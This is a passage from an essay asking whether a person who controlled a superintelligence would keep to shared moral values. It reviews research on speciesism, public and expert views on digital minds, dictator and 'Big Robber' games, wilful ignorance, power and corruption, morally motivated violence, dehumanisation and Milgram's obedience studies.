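People might rank animals low because they think animals have simpler minds, or simply because animals are not human, an attitude philosophers call speciesism. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments that separated these two explanations. When adults had to choose between a human and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities and an equal capacity to feel, most chose the human. They tended to favour the human even when the chimpanzee was clearly more intelligent.

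Caviola and colleagues then compared adults with children aged 6 to 10, using 122 participants in the United States and 185 in Spain. Participants heard a story in which magical snow had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others less so. All could feel pain and emotion equally. Two boats were sinking, and the participant could save only one. The researchers scored choosing the person as −1, choosing the monkey as 1 and "cannot decide" as 0.

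| Choice | US adults | US children | Spanish adults | Spanish children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever person or equally clever monkey | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.60 | −0.18 |
| Clever person or monkey cleverer than any human | −0.20 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.45 |

Adults strongly preferred saving a person to saving an equally clever monkey, while children preferred the person only weakly. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, adults were closer to an even split and children favoured the monkey. Intelligence therefore mattered as well as species, which might help digital minds, since they could be very intelligent. But adults also chose to save a clever person before a less clever one, and a ruler with the same preference for intelligence might neglect people with severe cognitive disabilities.

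*Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021) tested 622 people and also found a large gap between children and adults. Children aged 5 to 9 often chose to save several dogs over one human, and most chose to save ten pigs over one human. Almost all adults chose to save one human over even 100 dogs or pigs.

These results suggest that people acquire much of their speciesism as they grow up, so it may not be a fixed part of human nature. Wilks and colleagues suspect that it would be weaker in cultures where vegetarianism is common. Nobody has shown this yet, and the children in these studies all lived in Western countries. Caviola and colleagues note that most moral systems, across time and cultures, have ranked humans above all other animals. Any adult who took control of a superintelligence would probably have already absorbed that ranking.

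### The meat paradox

Most people decide what to eat every day, but few ever have to choose between a human life and a monkey's. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found overwhelming support for protecting animal welfare in a 2024 survey of 825 American adults. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that in another representative American sample from the same year, 90 percent ate meat and only 3 percent were vegetarian or vegan.

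People who object to hurting animals still pay others to raise and kill them, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. Someone who notices the conflict can give up meat, or can keep eating it and think less of the animal, and many seem to do the second. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* cites research that links denying that animals are sentient, or able to feel, with eating them and using them in laboratories. If people doubt that a being can feel partly because they benefit from using it, a controller who benefited from using digital minds would have the same motive to doubt that they can feel.

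Denial is only part of the explanation. Caviola and colleagues report that the children and adults in the study with dogs and pigs had similar beliefs about how much animals can feel and think. The adults accepted that animals feel but gave those feelings less weight, so convincing a controller that a being can suffer might not be enough to protect it.

Farming is weaker evidence of how a controller would treat animals than its scale suggests. Shoppers want cheap, tasty food and gain nothing from an animal's pain. A shopper who gives up chicken spares only a few birds, whereas a controller could close every factory farm with one order. But governments already have some of that power, and Caviola and colleagues observe that laws around the world strongly protect human life but give animals only minimal safeguards. Even a controller who isn't cruel could permit suffering on this scale by leaving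 farming as it is.

### What people think of digital minds

Nobody knows whether a computer can have experiences. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. The median expert put the chance that digital minds are possible at 90 percent and the chance that one would exist by 2050 at 50 percent. The median estimate was also that, within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds could together have as much capacity to benefit or suffer as a billion humans. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already took the subject seriously.

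Larger samples gave broadly similar dates. In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues asked the American public and 582 AI researchers the same questions. The public's median estimate was a 5 percent chance that some AI already had subjective experience, 30 percent by 2034 and 60 percent by 2100. The researchers' median estimates were 1, 25 and 70 percent.

People were much less willing to protect an AI that has experiences than to predict that one will exist. Even when the question assumed that an AI had experiences, support for protecting its welfare was far below support for protecting animals and closer to support for protecting businesses. Large majorities still thought that such an AI should have duties, including being honest and treating others well.

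On average, the public wanted to be about 62 percent confident that an AI had experiences before giving it any moral consideration. That cut-off could be dangerous in a ruler. Few people would demolish a building if there were a 40 percent chance that it was full of children, but a controller with this cut-off would ignore a 40 percent chance that a billion AI systems were suffering.

Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) found that Americans' moral concern for AI rose between the 2021 and 2023 rounds of the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In the late 2024 round, 17 percent of 1,099 adults believed that sentient AI already existed, 45 percent did not and 38 percent were unsure.

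In the same round, 66 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58 percent in 2021. A ban would prevent digital minds from suffering by preventing them from existing, but it isn't clear that this is why people support it. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59 percent of the public thought that AI with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them.

Newer surveys also show disagreement. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 42 percent of practitioners who work on AI and language technology strongly rejected the idea that AI would ever need protections like human rights, 17 percent rejected it less strongly, and 21 percent were neutral. Verasight's May 2026 poll, *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings*, sounds more favourable than it is, because anyone who believed that animals such as dogs have feelings would have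 agreed.

One of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), who had published on the subject, called the chance that current methods would create a conscious AI "exceedingly low", though not zero. Another thought that catastrophically bad decisions about AI welfare were reasonably likely in the 2030s.

### Has the circle been widening?

The optimistic forecast begins with history. Kirkland and colleagues summarise the usual account, in which people first cared only for kin and tribe, then for their cities, and eventually for people in faraway countries. They cite estimates that violent deaths in Europe fell ten- to fiftyfold between the Middle Ages and the twentieth century. Some legal changes have gone beyond humans. In 2008, Spain moved towards giving great apes a right to life and freedom from torture, and in 2012, New Zealand recognised the Whanganui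 River as a legal person.

Optimists also expect new technology to make kindness to animals cheap. Suppose a shopper would pay $1 to spare a chicken a miserable life, but factory-farmed chicken costs $3 less than a substitute that tastes the same. The shopper buys the chicken. If the price difference falls below $1, the same shopper buys the substitute, with no change in values. If the substitute becomes cheaper than chicken, even someone who doesn't care about chickens will buy it. A superintelligence could probably produce such substitutes, so a controller might end most animal farming without coming to care more about animals.

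This is a good argument that farmed animals would be better off, but it has gaps. Ham and bullfighting are culturally important in Spain, and substitutes may not satisfy the people who value them. A ruler who valued such traditions could keep them going. Cheap substitutes would also do little for wild animals, because most of their suffering is unrelated to food production.

Pessimists think that moral concern has widened selectively. The fall in violence that Kirkland and colleagues describe benefited humans, while over the last century farming grew into an industry that kills tens of billions of animals a year. Many excluded groups of humans won protection partly by protesting, voting or withholding their labour, which animals cannot do. On this view, what looks like growing compassion was partly a response to pressure, and a controller whom nobody could pressure might not extend moral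 concern any further.

Moral circles that have widened may also shrink again. Kirkland and colleagues found smaller circles among people who trusted others less and among those who saw a wide gap between rich and poor. They can't tell which causes which, but if distrust shrinks circles, a ruler who came to power through a bitter struggle might have a small one. Campaigners in a society with many centres of power can keep arguing until opinion changes, but a single controller could block the change for as long as they ruled.

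### A victim nobody recognises

Unlike animals, digital minds could plead their case in words. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed thought it likely that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently claim legal protection within ten years of the first one's creation. But developers can train a system not to say that it feels anything, and some experts thought companies would do so to avoid controversy. The median expert expected about 11 percent of digital minds to falsely deny having experiences. A person who controlled a superintelligence could order it to build digital workers that never complained.

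A system's claims to have feelings would not prove much either, because it could have learned to make them from human writing. Naaman and Pasquale argue in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (2026) that tests alone can never show whether an AI is conscious, because people must still decide what the results mean. If they are right, even a superintelligence might not be able to give its controller a conclusive answer, and the controller's prior beliefs would matter a great deal.

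People who build AI already disagree about whether it has interests that matter morally. Anthropic says it is unsure whether its model Claude does, and it has banned users from abusing its models. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman writes that AIs "do not feel, experience, or suffer" and must stay that way. He fears that nobody could control a highly capable AI that believed it had rights. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, also oppose legal personhood for AI and think today's systems are unlikely to be conscious, but they do not rule out artificial consciousness.

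If Suleyman is right, refusing AIs protection harms nobody, and protecting them could waste resources that people need or make a dangerous system harder to control. If he is wrong about some future system, a ruler who shared his certainty could cause enormous suffering without recognizing it, even if that ruler cared about preventing suffering.

Herd is optimistic about human controllers, but he lists as one of the main risks that a basically good ruler might never recognise that sentient AIs matter morally. He argues that such a ruler, unlike slaveholders or factory farmers, would gain nothing material from the mistake. That makes self-serving denial less likely, but only if the ruler does not depend on digital minds for labour. If they produced the wealth that made generosity cheap, freeing them could be costly.

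Unconscious AI that did the same work might be a harmless substitute for conscious digital minds. Anyone can tell meat from a substitute that didn't come from an animal, and if the substitute is cheaper, it can end the harm even if nobody cares about it. But conscious and unconscious AI workers might look the same and cost the same, so the controller would have to care enough to investigate which were conscious, and the investigation would have to succeed.

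## Do people keep to their stated values when nothing constrains them?

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd in Lydia who takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning it makes him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and seize the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man. He says most people believe both would steal and kill as they liked, because people behave justly only when they can't get away with injustice. He wants Socrates to prove this wrong, and Socrates argues that a just person is better off even with the ring. That argument is about how people should live, and it doesn't show how many would stay just if they had the ring.

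Premise 3, that a controller would act on the shared values, holds only if Glaucon's story is wrong about everyone who might gain control. People may behave well because they care about others, because they fear punishment, or because they want to look good to other people or to themselves. An observer usually can't tell which. The ring of Gyges in Glaucon's story frees its wearer from both punishment and observation by others. A controller of superintelligence would differ slightly, since everyone might see what he did and still be unable to stop him. No experiment can give anyone that much power, but researchers have removed some of the constraints one or two at a time.

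### When players can take as well as give

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, let some players in the dictator game take money as well as give it. In the basic version, each student got $5, and the dictators got another $5, which they could share with an anonymous student in another room. In other versions, the dictator could also take $1, or up to $5, from the other student. In the last version, both students first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

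| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could only give | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Could also take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Could also take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Could also take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

If dictators gave because they cared about the other student's income, the option to take should have made no difference to them, since anyone who would rather give $1 than nothing could still do so. List suspects that the range of choices changes what people think is expected of them. Giving nothing looks mean when it is the least generous choice, but fairly decent when the dictator could have taken all the other student's money. Nicholas Bardsley had already found much the same in a game where players could give up to seven units or take up to two.

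The effect has been replicated. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, found that the share of Czech students who gave something fell from 64 to 42 percent when they could also take, and they cite an earlier replication in which it fell from 74 to 34 percent. In another version of their experiment, recipients chose whether to enter the game, and the share fell only from 50 to 43 percent. With 144 dictators, the experiment was too small to establish that giving recipients this choice reduces the effect.

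Even so, many players took less than they could. In the Czech game without a choice to enter, about a third took the maximum. When List's students had earned their money, 66 percent neither gave nor took, so most dictators respected what the other student had worked for. Similar respect could protect anyone whose wealth the controller regards as earned. But if a superintelligence did nearly all the work, most people would have earned very little of what it produced, so this respect would protect them less.

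### Robbing sixteen people at once

A controller's decisions would affect a great many people, but most of these games have one victim. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and two colleagues designed the "Big Robber" game to test how people behave when there are more victims. In *Selfish to the Masses*, 640 students first played ordinary games in pairs, including the dictator game. Half of them then decided, anonymously, how much to take from the earnings of 16 other participants. They could take nothing, a tenth, a third or half, and taking half was worth about €100.

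*From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle* (Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues, 2024) reports that 180 of the 320 robbers took half and seven took nothing. Yet the same students had behaved normally in two-player games, giving part of €10 to someone who could not retaliate.

The designers explain this with a calculation. A dictator who keeps all 10 units and leaves one other person with nothing has 100 percent of the money, a gap of 100 percentage points. If 17 people start with 10 units each and one of them takes half of what each of the others has, the robber ends up with 90 of the 170 units, or 53 percent, and each victim has 3 percent. The gap is only 50 points, but the robber has gained 80 units. Someone who dislikes inequality but also likes money might therefore share with one person and still rob 16.

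The same arithmetic gives a worrying result when there are more victims. If the robber takes half from each of *n* people, the gap between his share and the average victim's is 50 points whatever *n* is, while his gain is 5*n* units. On this account, the discomfort of robbing people stays the same as the number of victims grows, but the reward keeps rising. A controller might feel differently, because he might picture the victims one by one or already be so rich that more money would mean nothing to him.

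Bachler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 119 student robbers. All of them took something, and 68 percent took half. In a second experiment, robbers could take everything. Students took 69 percent on average and finance professionals 64 percent, a difference that mostly disappeared after the researchers controlled for factors such as age and sex. The victims wrongly expected the professionals to take more than the students, and they underestimated how much the students would take.

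Robbers who had to agree on the amount with a partner took about as much as those who decided alone. Two people who both gain from a decision do not seem to restrain each other, at least when they communicate by text chat and have never met. This gives some reason to doubt that the members of a small ruling group would restrain each other.

The instructions called the robbers "Type I" and never mentioned stealing. The rules allowed them to take money, and in the second experiment the researchers had given the victims that money. So the game is weak evidence of whether students would rob someone in the street, but somewhat better evidence of how a ruler would behave, since a ruler decides what the rules allow.

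### Choosing not to know

People can also keep a clear conscience by not finding out how their choices affect others. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang used to test this. One player, the dictator, chose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the other player $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When dictators could see these amounts, 74 percent chose B, giving up $1 so the other player would get $4 more.

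In another version, dictators knew their own payoffs but not the other player's. A was equally likely to be worse for the other player, as before, or better. Dictators could find out which for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent did not, and 86 percent of those chose A. Among those who clicked and learned that A would hurt the other player, only 25 percent chose it. Dana and his co-authors conclude in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006) that many people are fair mainly because they dislike *appearing* unfair, to themselves or to others.

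*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis covering 6,531 participants, found that 40 percent avoided information they could easily have had. People behaved altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when they were given it.

Spiekermann and a colleague have put forward a kinder reading, that some people may believe fairness binds them only when they are certain of the consequences. Others may be inattentive. In Grossman and Hua (2025), *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent across 14 studies, and experiments in Norway failed to find the usual effect. Small details matter a good deal. In one experiment, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they were shown the information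 unless they opted out.

A controller could easily use the same excuse. He could tell a superintelligence to make his country rich and never ask what this did to people elsewhere, or whether the digital minds doing the work could suffer. The experiments on defaults suggest that it would help if the superintelligence reported such harms without being asked, but the controller could tell it to stop reporting them.

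Even when the facts are plain, people can choose an idea of fairness that suits them. Spiekermann describes an experiment by the economist James Konow in which people worked in pairs. Each person stuffed ten envelopes, but one was paid at a higher rate for reasons everyone knew were arbitrary. The better-paid person then divided the joint earnings, and on average kept 59 percent. Afterwards, the same people divided money between two strangers who had been in the same position. They had nothing to gain this time, but 39 percent of those whose choices Konow analysed still gave more to the better-paid stranger. People who had never divided money for themselves split the strangers' money equally. Some of the first group seem to have talked themselves into a principle that justified what they had already done.

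### What people think they would do

A candidate for control of a superintelligence might sincerely promise to hurt nobody. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) tested how well people predict their own behaviour when they can gain by causing pain. Volunteers got £20, which they could keep and possibly increase up to tenfold if they let another participant receive electric shocks. To spare the other participant, they had to give money back. Unlike in Milgram's obedience studies, no authority told them to continue.

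FeldmanHall told AAAS, an American scientific society, that when people were asked to imagine choosing between keeping money and sparing someone shocks, almost all said they would not keep the money. When the choice was real, everyone kept some of it and gave shocks.

These people may have been sincere about their values. In a second study, the researchers gradually added details to the imaginary version, and people's answers moved towards what others had really done (*What we say and what we do*). People apparently predict their own behaviour badly when they have too few details about the situation. Nobody can yet describe in realistic detail what it is like to command a superintelligence, so a candidate would probably be poor at predicting how they would behave.

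People can also underestimate how well they will behave. PsyPost describes a study in which students who had a real chance to cheat on a test cheated less than other students predicted they themselves would. The temptation made them nervous, and nervousness seems to have kept them honest. Rimma Teper, one of the researchers, thought that a larger reward, such as $100, might overcome it. A ruler who harmed distant people by giving an order to a machine might not feel very nervous in the first place.

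In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, participants chose between shocking one mouse and letting five others be shocked. They did not know the shocks were fake. People who only imagined the choice were twice as likely not to shock the single mouse. Among those who believed the choice was real, answers to standard trolley problems did not predict what they did. This is a reason to be careful with the trolley results from the Moral Machine website, which show what people say about killing one person to save five.

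### Lies that nobody could detect

The best evidence against Glaucon comes from experiments on lying. In the usual design, participants roll a die where nobody else can see it and report the number, and the researchers pay more for higher numbers. A liar can't be caught. If each point is worth $1, honest participants earn $3.50 on average, and those who always claim a six earn $6.

In 2019, the economists Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond published a meta-study of 90 experiments like this, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the die example, they would earn around $4.10. As with the lost wallets, larger rewards did not make people much more dishonest, though researchers had only tried rewards of up to about $50.

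This honesty is hard to explain by fear of punishment, but not all of it is necessarily sincere. Abeler and his co-authors ran new experiments to compare possible explanations. The explanations that fitted best combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be *seen* as honest. For example, some players who lie claim a five instead of a six, which earns them less money but looks less suspicious.

People rarely lie about a die, but they take half of what 16 others have in the Big Robber game. This may be because the game offered taking as a legitimate choice, while everyone recognises a false report as a lie. Lying may also feel worse than taking because the player has to say something false. If the first explanation is right, people's restraint depends heavily on rules they did not write. A controller could write his own rules and make almost anything he wanted to do legitimate.

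### When nobody seems to be studying them

Participants in all these games know that researchers will look at the results, even if nobody can connect a choice with a name. The anthropologists Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer tried to avoid this problem in an experiment at Las Vegas bus stops, which they describe in *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* A man working for the researchers pretended to be in a hurry to reach the airport. He approached someone waiting alone and offered them $20 in casino chips, which he said he had no time to cash. A second man working for the researchers stood nearby, talking on the phone. In one version, the first man added that the person could split the chips with "that guy" however they wanted.

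None of the 60 people who received chips in these two versions gave any away. A third group knew they were in a study and privately divided their chips between two envelopes. Winking and Mizer conclude, in the abstract published by Decision Science News, that experiments may substantially exaggerate how generous people are.

However, the man on the phone was a poor substitute for the second player in a laboratory game. He had not come to the bus stop to take part in anything, and sharing with him meant interrupting a stranger's call. People rarely split a windfall with whoever is standing nearby, and they may not think it unfair to keep it.

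*From the lab to the field* (Stoop, 2014) found the opposite in another field experiment with a dictator game. People who did not know they were in an experiment were as generous as people who did, and students were as generous as members of the general public. Together, the two experiments suggest that people sometimes give mainly because they know they are being studied, but that this knowledge sometimes has little effect. Whether the situation makes someone feel responsible for the other person may matter more.

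A controller might not feel responsible for most of the world. Ordinary people with money in their pockets pass strangers all day without giving them any, and they don't usually think this violates their values.

### Does power corrupt?

So far, the participants have been ordinary people with fewer constraints than usual. Having power could also change the person. In 2015, Samuel Bendahan and three colleagues published experiments in which some participants became leaders and decided how much they and their followers would earn. A leader could choose a payout that was good for the group, or one that gave the leader more and the group as a whole less. The researchers varied how many followers and payout options each leader had.

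In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders were more corrupt when they had more followers and when they had more options. The second study followed 240 participants over repeated decisions. People who had scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone, but I would put less weight on this finding because combined effects of this kind are hard to establish with so few people.

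Katherine DeCelles and three colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2012. They measured people's moral identity, or how much traits such as kindness and fairness mattered to their sense of who they were. In one experiment, about 100 students wrote about either an ordinary day or a time when they had felt powerful. Each student then took between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool. More points meant a better chance of winning $100, but if the group took too much, nobody would win.

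Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, however strong their moral identity was. Among students who had written about power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of working adults showed a similar pattern. DeCelles and her colleagues think power makes people with a strong moral identity more alert to moral questions and makes other people less alert to them.

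Choosing a controller with a good character would be enough if DeCelles is right, but if Bendahan is right, the benefit would wear off over time. The two results are compatible, since DeCelles measured what people did just after recalling a time they had power, and Bendahan measured what leaders did as they went on using it. Bendahan's design is closer to ruling, because the leaders really controlled other people's pay.

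Some well-known findings on power have failed to replicate. In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that standing in an expansive "power pose" for a couple of minutes raised testosterone and made people take more risks. A larger study with 200 participants, published in 2015, found that the poses made people report feeling more powerful but did not change their hormones or behaviour. Carney has since said she no longer believes in the effect.

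Another influential study, from 2006, found that people who had just remembered having power were worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. About 20 research groups tested this again in Many Labs 3, a replication project published in 2016, and did not find the effect. DeCelles's experiment also asked people to remember having power, so its result is less certain than it looks. The replication failures don't affect Bendahan's experiments, which gave people real power, though those need repeating too.

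### Which motives would survive absolute power?

The controller would no longer fear punishment, at least if the superintelligence obeyed them reliably and nobody else had a comparable one. It is hard to say how much of their good conduct would disappear with that fear. The die experiments show that many people stay honest when they have no punishment to fear.

Concern for appearance might still constrain a controller who could not be overthrown, because he might want to be loved or remembered as a great benefactor. But other people can only judge what they know about. Spiekermann reports an experiment in which 701 readers of a German newspaper said how they would divide either €1,000 or €3,000 with someone else. When the other person would not learn the total, 7.6 percent of them offered exactly €500 out of €3,000, which looks like half of the smaller sum. When the other person would learn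 it, only 2.6 percent did. A controller could similarly appear generous by announcing only a small part of a superintelligence's output and sharing half of that. He could also influence what people know by having the superintelligence write the news.

He would find it harder to hide from himself, and the wish to think well of himself would survive any amount of power. But that wish is a weak safeguard because it is easy to satisfy. The people who did not click the button, and those who decided that the better-paid stranger deserved more, probably thought well of themselves. A ruler surrounded by flatterers and advised by a machine that could produce an argument for anything would have far more help in justifying what he did.

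Of these motives, only sincere concern for others would reliably protect people who were out of sight and had no influence. The hidden-information game gives a rough idea of how common it is. Fifty-six percent of dictators looked, and 75 percent of those who found a conflict gave up $1 to help the other player, which gives about 42 percent (0.56 × 0.75), a sizeable minority. That figure could be too low for a controller, because someone who would not give up $1 out of $6 might gladly help if he would not notice the expense. Herd's case for optimism rests on this possibility. But the Big Robber game shows that people who are kind to one person at a small cost may still do great harm to many when the gain is large. Even someone with all the money he could use would still have power, status and territory to gain.

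These are guesses from small games. Apart from the newspaper's game, which paid real money to one pair of readers, none offered more than a few hundred pounds or euros, and participants mostly gave or took money that researchers had just handed them. Behaviour in games can be a poor guide to ordinary life, even in a small community. Gurven and Winking found in *Collective Action in Action* that how much the Tsimane of Bolivia gave in experiments did not reliably match how much food they shared or how much they contributed to a feast.

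Knowing about the study could bias the results in either direction. Players may give because they think the researchers expect it, or because giving is the only thing the game lets them do. Likewise, some of the robbers may have taken money because the game seemed to be about taking.

The power in these experiments was also brief. Bendahan's leaders gave it up when the session ended and went back to ordinary life in a society that could punish them, while a controller might rule securely for decades.

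## How do people with ordinary moral values come to commit atrocities?

In most of the games, people gained money by harming others, and some preferred not to know what they had done. People who think they are doing right have no need to avoid knowing. A man who kills his sister's murderer may go to prison and never regret the killing. If many atrocities are like this, premise 3 could be true and still offer little protection, because people would be killing for values that nearly everyone shares.

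### Violence that feels right

In *Virtuous Violence* (2015), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most violence is morally motivated. Their cases range from the heroes of the *Iliad* to parents who smack a child. They argue that people use violence to create, protect and repair relationships, and that four moral motives govern relationships everywhere.

| Motive | What it asks of people | Violence it can justify |
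|---|---|---|
| Unity | Protect your own and share their fate | Brothers kill a sister to cleanse the family's honour |
| Hierarchy | Obey those above you and guide those below | A father beats a disobedient son |
| Equality | Give back what you receive | A husband kills his wife's murderer |
| Proportionality | Reward and punish people as they deserve | A state executes a murderer |

The common core is easy to recognise here. Unity is close to care for one's own people, equality is a form of reciprocity, and proportionality is one idea of fairness.

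Fiske and Rai's evidence comes from comparing violent practices across many cultures and periods. According to a summary in Grossi (2015), *The Moral Foundations of Violence*, the perpetrators and onlookers saw the violence as just in every case, and sometimes the victims did too. This is good evidence that moral violence is widespread, but weaker evidence that *most* violence is moral, because communities openly defend their feuds and executions, while muggers rarely leave a justification that anthropologists can study. Fiske and Rai also accept, in *The prevailing wisdom* (2014), a chapter of the book, that people usually have many motives at once, some pushing them towards violence and others away from it.

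### Reasons or excuses?

Perhaps perpetrators do what they want and find a moral reason for it later. The psychologist Albert Bandura called silencing one's conscience moral disengagement. On this account, as Dahl and Waltzer (2018) describe it in *Moral disengagement as psychological construct*, people first choose an action and then delude themselves into thinking it permissible. The overpaid workers in Konow's experiment seem to have done something similar. But Dahl and Waltzer doubt that people usually make moral decisions this way, because they think reasoning about principles is central to how people judge what to do. Fiske has said that his own theory is about what drives perpetrators to act, not just how they excuse themselves.

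People who commit atrocities may be acting on moral conviction or using morality as an excuse for greed. The difference matters for a controller of superintelligence, because a ruler who already has everything will have little use for the excuse but will still have the conviction.

One way to tell the two apart is to change what people gain by hurting someone, as Rai did in later experiments. UC San Diego's *Study Suggests People Hurt Other People to Signal Their Own Goodness* reports that people who hurt others for moral reasons do not respond rationally to material benefits. In one game, offering people a bonus for punishing an unfair player nearly halved their willingness to do it, apparently because taking the money would make them look greedy. This result is hard to explain by greed, but it does suggest that some people punish partly to look good, which is different from sincerely believing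 that the victim deserves it.

### Must killers see their victims as less than human?

A popular explanation of atrocities is dehumanisation, which means seeing other people as less than fully human. On this view, most people feel bound not to hurt fellow humans, so killers must first stop seeing their victims as human. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) argue in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* that this is true only of violence for gain, in which the perpetrator has no wish to hurt anyone but does so to get something else.

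Five online experiments with Americans measured how far people thought a victim could plan, feel pain, love and hate. In one, people who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of using them (a correlation of −0.39 between perceived humanity and approval). But seeing less of a mind in murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to approval of killing them (−0.01). A second experiment found the same contrast between drone strikes that kill Iraqi civilians and those that kill terrorists.

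In the third experiment, 363 people imagined having the chance to break a stranger's thumb. Some would get $2 million for doing it, while others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The stranger was either just "a man" or John, who was ambitious and imaginative but also insecure. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to break his thumb for money averaged 4.6 when he was just a man and 3.9 when he was John. When he was a recruiter, the description made no real difference (4.0 and 4.1). The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant by the usual standard, so this experiment is suggestive at best.

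The last two experiments tested the reverse, whether imagining hurting someone changes how much of a mind people see in him. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 then saw less of a mind in him, as if to make the act easier. People who imagined pricking an evil stranger as punishment did not. When the evil stranger was asleep, they even saw more of a mind in him than people who had not imagined hurting him did.

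Rai and colleagues explain this by what punishment requires. To deserve punishment, a victim must have been able to choose, which is why nobody takes revenge on a falling rock. For the punishment to satisfy the punisher, the victim must also be able to suffer and understand why. This would explain why murderous regimes have staged show trials and tortured people into confessing to invented crimes, since a regime would have no reason to want confessions from victims it thought of as vermin.

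FORRT's record of the paper lists one successful replication, from 2024. It was part of a project in which 54 percent of the studies replicated and effects averaged less than half their original size (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*).

Other researchers think dehumanisation can also contribute to moral violence. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found that the more outraged people were by a crime, the more they dehumanised the offender. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization on Support for Intergroup Violence*, pooled earlier studies covering 128,022 people and found that openly calling a group less than human was associated with support for violence against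 it, even after accounting for dislike. They then showed some of 753 Americans an article and a video in which Russian soldiers expressed remorse for invading Ukraine. Support for war crimes against Russian soldiers fell by 0.6 points on a 7-point scale, apparently largely because viewers saw the soldiers as more human.

The two camps mean partly different things by dehumanization. Rai and colleagues mean failing to see that someone has a mind, while Landry and colleagues mean putting someone below the human standard. A person can put an enemy below that standard and still see their mind, by believing that the enemy plans and suffers like anyone else but is thoroughly evil.

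Nazi propaganda may have first discouraged sympathy for Jews and then encouraged people to blame them. *Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) counted words about mental life in passages about Jews from 1927 to 1945. Words for feelings grew rarer in the years before mass killing began in July 1941, and words for planning and intention became more common afterwards. The evidence is limited, because only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse.

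Reminding a ruler that his victims are human might therefore save people who are merely in his way, but it would be less likely to save people he thinks are guilty.

### Obeying orders or believing in the work

Most people who carry out an atrocity did not plan it. In 1961, the psychologist Stanley Milgram began testing how far ordinary Americans would go when someone in authority told them to hurt a stranger. In the first experiment he published, 40 men thought they were helping with a study of memory at Yale University. The experimenter told each man to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every mistake, going up 15 volts each time to a maximum of 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases.

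In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 26 of the 40 participants followed instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. Psychiatrists whom Milgram had asked for a prediction expected about one person in a thousand to go that far.

Milgram thought that people under authority stop feeling responsible and see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher disagree. They argue that participants continued because they identified with the scientist and believed his research was worthwhile, which they call engaged followership. They point out that the last of the four phrases, "You have no other choice, you must go on", was the only plain order, and it worked badly. In a partial replication published in 2009, nobody continued after hearing it.

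That could be because only the most reluctant people heard the last phrase. To test this, Haslam, Reicher and a colleague gave different people different phrases during an increasingly unpleasant online task. People told that the experiment required them to continue went further than people ordered to continue.

However, when the sociologists Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz studied recordings of interviews held right after Milgram's sessions, they found that obedient participants most often said they had not believed the learner was really being harmed. Far fewer talked about the importance of the research. Some participants may have obeyed because they trusted that a respectable university would not let anyone get hurt.

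A controller of superintelligence would have no experimenter giving him orders. If Milgram was right, that is mildly reassuring, because the controller would have no one above him to pass responsibility to, though he might pass it to the superintelligence by doing whatever it advised. It is less reassuring if Haslam and Reicher are right, because he would then need only a cause he believed in to commit an atrocity.

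### The policemen at Józefów

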